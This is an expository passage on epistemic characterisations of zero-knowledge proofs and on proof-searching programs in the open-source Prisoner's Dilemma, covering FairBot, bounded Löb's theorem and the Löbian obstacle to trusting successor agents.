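As written, the formula requires the prover to know that m is a proof, but not to have m. In the random-number example, b knew that n would be a proof although n never reached b. To express a proof of knowledge, the formula would also have to require the prover to have m. Kramer also conjectured, as a counterpart of simulation, that the verifier would know from φ alone anything it would know from a zero-knowledge proof of φ.

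### Knowledge for a verifier with limited power

In *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Zero Knowledge*, Halpern, Moses and Tuttle (1988) introduced "practical knowledge", which accounts for an agent's limited computing power. They used it to define interactive proofs and showed that a zero-knowledge prover leaks no practical knowledge of facts other than the one being proved. They left open whether some formula about knowledge is true exactly when a proof is zero-knowledge.

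Halpern, Pass and Raman (2009), in *An epistemic characterization of zero knowledge*, found such a formula. As Wang explains, they treat knowing a fact about the initial state as being able to generate a witness for it. In the graph example, a witness might be a renumbering that turns G₀ into G₁. The facts in question are those whose witnesses can be checked in polynomial time. The system is "relation hiding" if the following holds for every such fact, whatever strategy V follows:

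if V can generate a witness with probability λ at some time during the conversation, then V could already generate one at time 0 with probability at least λ − ε,

where ε is negligible. The condition applies when x is true and P has a witness for it. Halpern, Pass and Raman proved that an interactive proof is computationally zero-knowledge exactly when the system of all its possible conversations is relation hiding.

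Zero knowledge implies relation hiding because if V has a method for generating a witness from a finished conversation, it can simulate a conversation at time 0 and apply the same method to that. The proof of the converse uses a particular fact whose witnesses V can generate after talking to P. Relation hiding implies that V could also have generated witnesses for this fact beforehand, and the proof uses that ability to construct a simulator.

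This definition avoids the omniscience of the state model. Two graphs may be isomorphic in every state even though V cannot find a renumbering. The definition also concerns only what V gains. In the four-point example, V can already find s at time 0, so the protocol hides nothing from V, but V also gains nothing from it.

*Knowledge and Security* (2013) contrasts simulation with the usual way of modelling secrecy, which ensures that there are enough states the agent cannot tell apart. Four years after Halpern, Pass and Raman's result, it still calls the relationship between zero knowledge and classical epistemic logic "essentially unexplored".

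### Negligible error in a justification logic

Lehnherr, Ognjanović and Studer's two-agent logic keeps explicit reflection and adds probabilities. They write f^n_t for V's view of a protocol run in which P uses evidence t, where n measures the complexity of the run, such as the difficulty of the challenge. V need not have t itself. Their main axioms, with Pr for probability and K_P for what the prover knows, are as follows.

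| Name | Axiom | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | t:_P α → Pr(f^n_t :_V K_P α) ≥ 1 − 1/n^k | If P has evidence t for α, the run very probably gives V a reason to think that P knows α. |
| Soundness | ¬(t:_P α) → Pr(f^n_t :_V K_P α) ≤ 1/n^k | If t is not P's evidence for α, the run very probably gives V no such reason. |
| Zero knowledge | t:_P α → Pr(f^n_t :_V (t:_P α)) ≤ 1/n^k | The run very probably does not reveal P's evidence to V. |

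To make the error negligible, these bounds must hold for every k once n exceeds a threshold m that may depend on k. The logic cannot express "for every k there is an m", so Lehnherr and colleagues assign a set of formulas to each pair (m, k). The axioms for exponent k apply to the formulas in that set when n > m. A formula is interactively provable if, for every k, it belongs to the set assigned to (m, k) for some m. Lehnherr and colleagues also allow runs of infinite complexity ω, for which the probabilities may differ from 0 or 1 by an infinitesimal amount.

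Lehnherr and colleagues compare this with Yavorskaya's verification axiom, which gives V a reason for t:_P α. The axiom resembles an ordinary NP proof, where P sends its certificate and V checks it. In a zero-knowledge proof, V instead gets a reason for K_P α, which does not specify why P knows α. Since what P knows is true, V can use this reason to construct one for α.

Reflection always holds for V's reasons, so the only possible error is that a run fails to give V a reason. This fits the graph protocol poorly. Suppose α is a mathematical statement that is false in every state. By reflection, V cannot have a reason to think that P knows α in any state, so the probability that it has one is 0. But a cheating prover can still get V to accept a false statement after 20 rounds with probability (1/2)^20. V would then accept without a reason and be unable to tell. The logic cannot describe this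 mistake because it has formulas only for V's reasons, not for V's acceptance.

Lehnherr and colleagues say they cannot use the simulator definition of zero knowledge either, because they would have to treat the simulator as an agent and express that two terms are indistinguishable. They therefore call a protocol "evidentially zero-knowledge" if the probability that V learns P's evidence is negligible.

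Being evidentially zero-knowledge is a weaker requirement than being zero-knowledge. Suppose the two graphs are very large and P also tells V where s sends half of the points. V might still be unable to work out the rest of s, so the protocol could count as evidentially zero-knowledge. But it would not be relation hiding if V could not have found that half of s by itself.

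## Programs that search for proofs about each other

In a zero-knowledge proof, the prover convinces the verifier by answering questions, without revealing the proof. Two programs that can read each other's source code may not need to communicate, because each can find the relevant proof alone. Researchers in agent foundations, the theory of how idealised decision-makers reason about themselves and one another, have studied such programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The game is played once, with payoffs such as these, where the program's own payoff comes first.

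| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Program cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Program defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the opponent does. Two players who choose separately therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

If the programs can read each other's code, one program's choice can depend on how the other would choose. The simplest example cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting a different program, since the other player's copy would then defect. But Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to break this cooperation.

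### Cooperation from Löb's theorem

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces comparing code with searching for a proof. Its program FairBot cooperates with an opponent X exactly when Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that X cooperates with FairBot. The fixed-point lemma used to prove Löb's theorem allows this definition to refer to FairBot itself.

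Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved. Defection can seem inevitable, because each needs a proof that the other cooperates and neither can go first. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty a version of the question of what two FairBots would do, and around 95% predicted defection.

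Let the two programs be FairBot₁ and FairBot₂, whose source code may differ. Let A be the statement that FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂, and B the statement that FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁.

| Step | PA derives | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prov(B) → A | FairBot₁'s code |
| 2 | Prov(A) → B | FairBot₂'s code |
| 3 | Prov(A ∧ B) → Prov(A) ∧ Prov(B) | a proof of both gives a proof of each |
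| 4 | Prov(A ∧ B) → A ∧ B | steps 1 to 3 |
| 5 | A ∧ B | step 4 and Löb's theorem |

Step 4 is existential reflection for A ∧ B. PA can derive it because, if A ∧ B had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves A ∧ B.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the argument for two copies of FairBot and assumes that the theory is sound in order to conclude that they cooperate. It could drop that assumption, because each FairBot is defined to cooperate if PA proves that the other cooperates. Once PA has proved both statements, both bots cooperate, so the statements are true.

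The same reasoning can produce mutual defection. Critch and colleagues describe a program called CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", which defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two copies of CUPOD with large enough search limits defect against each other, even though the program sounds more generous than FairBot.

The two FairBots must receive each other's code, but nobody has to send them a proof. Given the code, A and B are statements of arithmetic, so either program can find the proof by itself.

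The programs also do not have to use the same theory. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot searching for proofs in PA + Con(PA) cooperates with one searching in PA + ¬Con(PA), although the two theories contradict each other. Both theories contain PA, so either program can use a PA-proof of A ∧ B. But the false axiom makes the second program exploitable. An opponent that cooperates if and only if PA proves 0=1 will defect, since PA is consistent. PA + ¬Con(PA) nevertheless proves that this opponent cooperates, so the FairBot using that theory cooperates and gets 0.

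A proof about the opponent's code also helps only if the opponent is running that code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that receive only a probability for each possible opponent. Its modified FairBot cooperates if the candidates that provably cooperate with it have a total probability of at least α. It can be exploited when the actual opponent is one of the other candidates. In one series of experiments with α = 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the programs' information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared. With α = 1, full cooperation required complete information.

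### A limit on the search

FairBot as defined so far could not run on a computer, because its search would never end if there were no proof. Critch therefore defines FairBot_k, which looks for a proof of at most k symbols and defects if there is none. Prov_k(F) means that F has a proof of at most k symbols.

Simply replacing Prov with Prov_k in Löb's theorem would give a false result. Because PA can check every candidate, it derives Prov_k(F) → F for any fixed k, even when F is 0=1. If Prov_k(F) → F were enough to yield F, PA would therefore be inconsistent. Critch's theorem instead requires a single derivation that covers all k. Let p(k) be a formula about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If the theory derives

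∀k (Prov_{f(k)}(p(k)) → p(k)),

then there is a threshold K such that it derives p(k) for all k > K, again in a single derivation. When p(k) is always 0=1, the premise amounts to the consistency of the theory, which the theory cannot derive.

How fast f must grow depends on how many symbols it takes to prove that a given proof exists. If this number is proportional to the length of the given proof, as Critch expects for systems designed for easy checking, f only has to outgrow every multiple of log k. The logarithm appears because writing the number k takes about log k digits. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, for their own system and show that it is enough for FairBot.

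For two copies of FairBot_k, let p(k) be the statement that they cooperate, and let f(k) = k. The premise follows from the code by the same argument for every k, because if p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, both copies find it and cooperate. So the theory proves p(k) for all large k. A proof for a particular k needs a fixed number of symbols plus roughly log k more, so it fits within the k-symbol limit once k is large.

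Critch extends this to programs with different code and different limits. He calls a program with parameter k fair if the theory proves that the program cooperates whenever some proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols shows that the opponent cooperates with it. Here ℓ is the length of the opponent's code, and G is a function that grows faster than ℓ, so the program searches longer when its opponent is more complicated. For any two fair programs, there is a threshold r such that they cooperate if both their parameters exceed r.

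### When one limit is too short

Suppose Short is FairBot with a limit of 10 symbols, and Long is FairBot with a limit large enough to cooperate with its own copy. Short cooperates only if it finds a proof that Long cooperates with it. As Duclaux and colleagues count symbols, a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and a sentence naming both programs has more than 10 symbols. Short therefore finds no proof and defects.

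This makes "Short cooperates with Long" false. Tracing Short's search gives a PA proof that Short defects, so if PA is consistent, it has no proof of any length that Short cooperates. Long's search therefore fails too, and both programs defect.

Critch considers only the case where both FairBots have the same limit and it is too short for any proof. They also defect in that case. His theorem requires both parameters to exceed the threshold, so it does not apply to Short and Long. The table compares this pair with some easier cases.

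| Program | Opponent | Does the opponent cooperate? | Does the program find a proof? | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | one that always cooperates | yes | no | defects |
| Long | one that always cooperates | yes | yes | cooperates |
| Long | its copy | yes | yes | cooperates |
| Short | Long | no | no | defects |
| Long | Short | no | no | defects |

When Short meets a program that always cooperates, it is in much the same position as agent b, who never received the random number n. The proof exists, but Short does not have it. Against Long, Short's inability to find proofs also determines whether there is anything for either program to prove.

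What is provable about these programs therefore depends on which proofs each can find. But raising Short's limit gives us a different program, and "this program cooperates with Long" is then a different statement of arithmetic, so no statement changes from unprovable to provable.

Sending a proof to Short would not help, because Short's code has no step for reading one and there is no proof that Long cooperates with Short. Other programs could still benefit from help with the search. Critch and colleagues point out that trying strings in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. If the right proof were the first string tried, two FairBots would cooperate almost immediately.

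### Proving that a search fails

A large limit does not guarantee mutual cooperation. Critch and colleagues conjectured that for large k, FairBot_k defects against CUPOD with the same limit, while CUPOD cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved this for every k, in a version of PA with symbols for the two actions, and checked the proof in Lean.

Their theory specifies that the two symbols stand for 0 and 1, but not which is which. Exchanging them throughout a proof therefore gives another proof of the same length. The exchange also turns FairBot_k and CUPOD into each other, so the two programs must choose opposite actions. If FairBot_k cooperated, it would have a proof that CUPOD cooperates, which would be false. So FairBot_k defects and CUPOD cooperates.

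The statement that CUPOD cooperates is therefore true, and a long enough calculation proves it, since both searches are finite. But every proof has more than k symbols, so FairBot_k never finds one. Raising both limits together does not change this result.

The difficulty is that CUPOD cooperates only because its search fails, and a proof that a search fails may be longer than anything the search covers. Duclaux and colleagues give another example whose outcome is still unknown. In it, FairBot_k plays a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent is CUPOD. No such proof exists, so the program cooperates. If FairBot_k could prove this within k symbols, the theory could also prove in about k symbols that no proof of up to about k symbols ends in a contradiction. It is not known whether consistency proofs can be that short. A consistency proof covering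 proofs of up to n symbols is known only to need at least n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0.

### Relying on whatever another program proves

FairBot acts on a proof without first proving that proofs can be relied on. Barasz and colleagues argue from outside PA that no opponent can exploit it: if PA is sound and FairBot cooperates with X, then X cooperates too. By FairBot's definition, this conditional is equivalent to

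Prov(F) → F, where F is "X cooperates with FairBot".

FairBot's safety against X is therefore an instance of existential reflection, and by Löb's theorem PA can prove it only if PA proves that X cooperates. If the opponent always defects, PA cannot prove that FairBot defects, because proving that is equivalent to proving Con(PA). To cooperate, Barasz and colleagues' more cautious program, PrudentBot, also requires a proof in PA + Con(PA) that its opponent defects against a program that always defects.

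This limitation matters when one program must justify relying on another. Suppose P takes an action only if its theory T proves the action safe, and P must decide whether to build a program Q that will act on proofs Q finds itself. P could approve Q in advance if T proved "if Q's theory proves F, then F" for every safety claim F that may come up. Prov_Q(F) denotes the provability of F in Q's theory.

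If Q's theory is also T, then by Löb's theorem, P can derive Prov_Q(F) → F only when T already proves F. The same limit applies when Q's theory is stronger, provided T can prove that Q's theory contains T.

| Step | T derives | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prov_T(F) → Prov_Q(F) | every proof in T is also a proof in Q's theory |
| 2 | Prov_Q(F) → F | assumption |
| 3 | Prov_T(F) → F | steps 1 and 2 |
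| 4 | F | step 3 and Löb's theorem |

P can therefore trust Q's theory only on statements that P could have proved itself. If Q has a T-proof of F, P could in principle find that proof too. But P has no reason to approve Q before knowing which statements Q will prove.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this difficulty in 2013 and called it the "Löbian obstacle". They asked when a program can approve a successor that uses the same kind of reasoning. This property is called tiling because each successor can then approve another in the same way, indefinitely.

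P can prove the reflection principle for some theories weaker than its own. If P uses PA and Q uses only finitely many of PA's axioms, then PA proves Prov_Q(F) → F for every F. The proof uses a definition of truth for formulas of limited complexity, as does Artemov's selector proof of consistency.

If P uses PA + Con(PA) and Q uses PA, P can accept some of Q's results. Suppose Q proves that every number passes a certain test, and the test can be checked for each number by calculation. If some number n failed, PA would also prove that n fails, making PA inconsistent, which P's extra axiom rules out. P can therefore conclude that every number passes. But Con(PA) does not justify reflection for all statements. If F is ¬Con(PA), then for P the formula Prov(F) → F is equivalent to the consistency of P's own theory, which P cannot derive.

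This suggests a chain of successors, each with a weaker theory than the program that built it. Barasz and colleagues use a suitable sequence, in which PA+0 is PA and PA+(n+1) is PA+n with the added axiom that PA+n is consistent. A program using PA+3 could accept a PA+2 successor's results when they are testable by calculation, and so on down to PA. But a program using PA could not approve a successor that also used PA, so this chain would stop there.

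Agents can avoid the obstacle in special settings. Soares (2014) reports in *Tiling agents in causal graphs* that certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors if they can prove some basic properties of their environment, and shows that causal graphs with a particular structure qualify. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that maximise expected utility. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and sketch their own first basic results on when such agents keep their properties over time.

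Limiting Q's proofs to N symbols also helps in principle, since PA can derive reflection for proofs of up to that length. But P must find the derivation before it can rely on Q, and checking every candidate could take far longer than Q's own search. P also needs a new derivation whenever N increases.

### Underivable and false reflection

The Löbian obstacle differs from Kramer's counterexample. If PA's axioms are true, every statement that Q proves in PA is true, whether or not P has seen the proof, but P cannot derive this general principle. We can add reflection for PA as a new axiom without introducing falsehoods. In Kramer's Logic of Interactive Proofs (LiP), explicit reflection is false in some states, so adding it is not safe.

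When agent b receives the proof n, the statement "b has n" becomes true. A program P that receives Q's proof of a theorem instead gains a way to establish something that was already true.

Suppose Q sends P a derivation d of F. By checking each line, P can prove that d is a derivation of F in Q's theory. If both programs use PA, P can then infer F by explicit reflection for d. P needs no general principle about Q's proofs, and Q need not be honest, because a faulty derivation would fail the check.

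If Q uses an axiom that P does not accept, P can still check the derivation, but it can conclude only that the result holds if the axiom does. The following table assumes that P uses PA and that PA's axioms are true.

| Q's theory | Is Prov_Q(F) → F true for every F? | For which F can P derive it? | What P can conclude from a received proof of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| finitely many axioms of PA | yes | every F | F |
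| PA | yes | only those that PA proves | F |
| PA + Con(PA) | yes | only those that PA proves | if PA is consistent, then F |
| PA + ¬Con(PA) | no | only those that PA proves | if PA is inconsistent, then F |

Reflection is false in the last row, as it can be in LiP, but here the cause is a false axiom. F can be false even when P has the derivation, so Kramer's condition that the agent has the proof would not restore reflection.

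Receiving proofs does not remove the Löbian obstacle either. P can check any proof that Q sends, but it has to decide whether to build Q before Q has proved anything. If P instead checks every proof before Q acts, it does not need to trust Q's theory, but Q can act only as fast as P can check.
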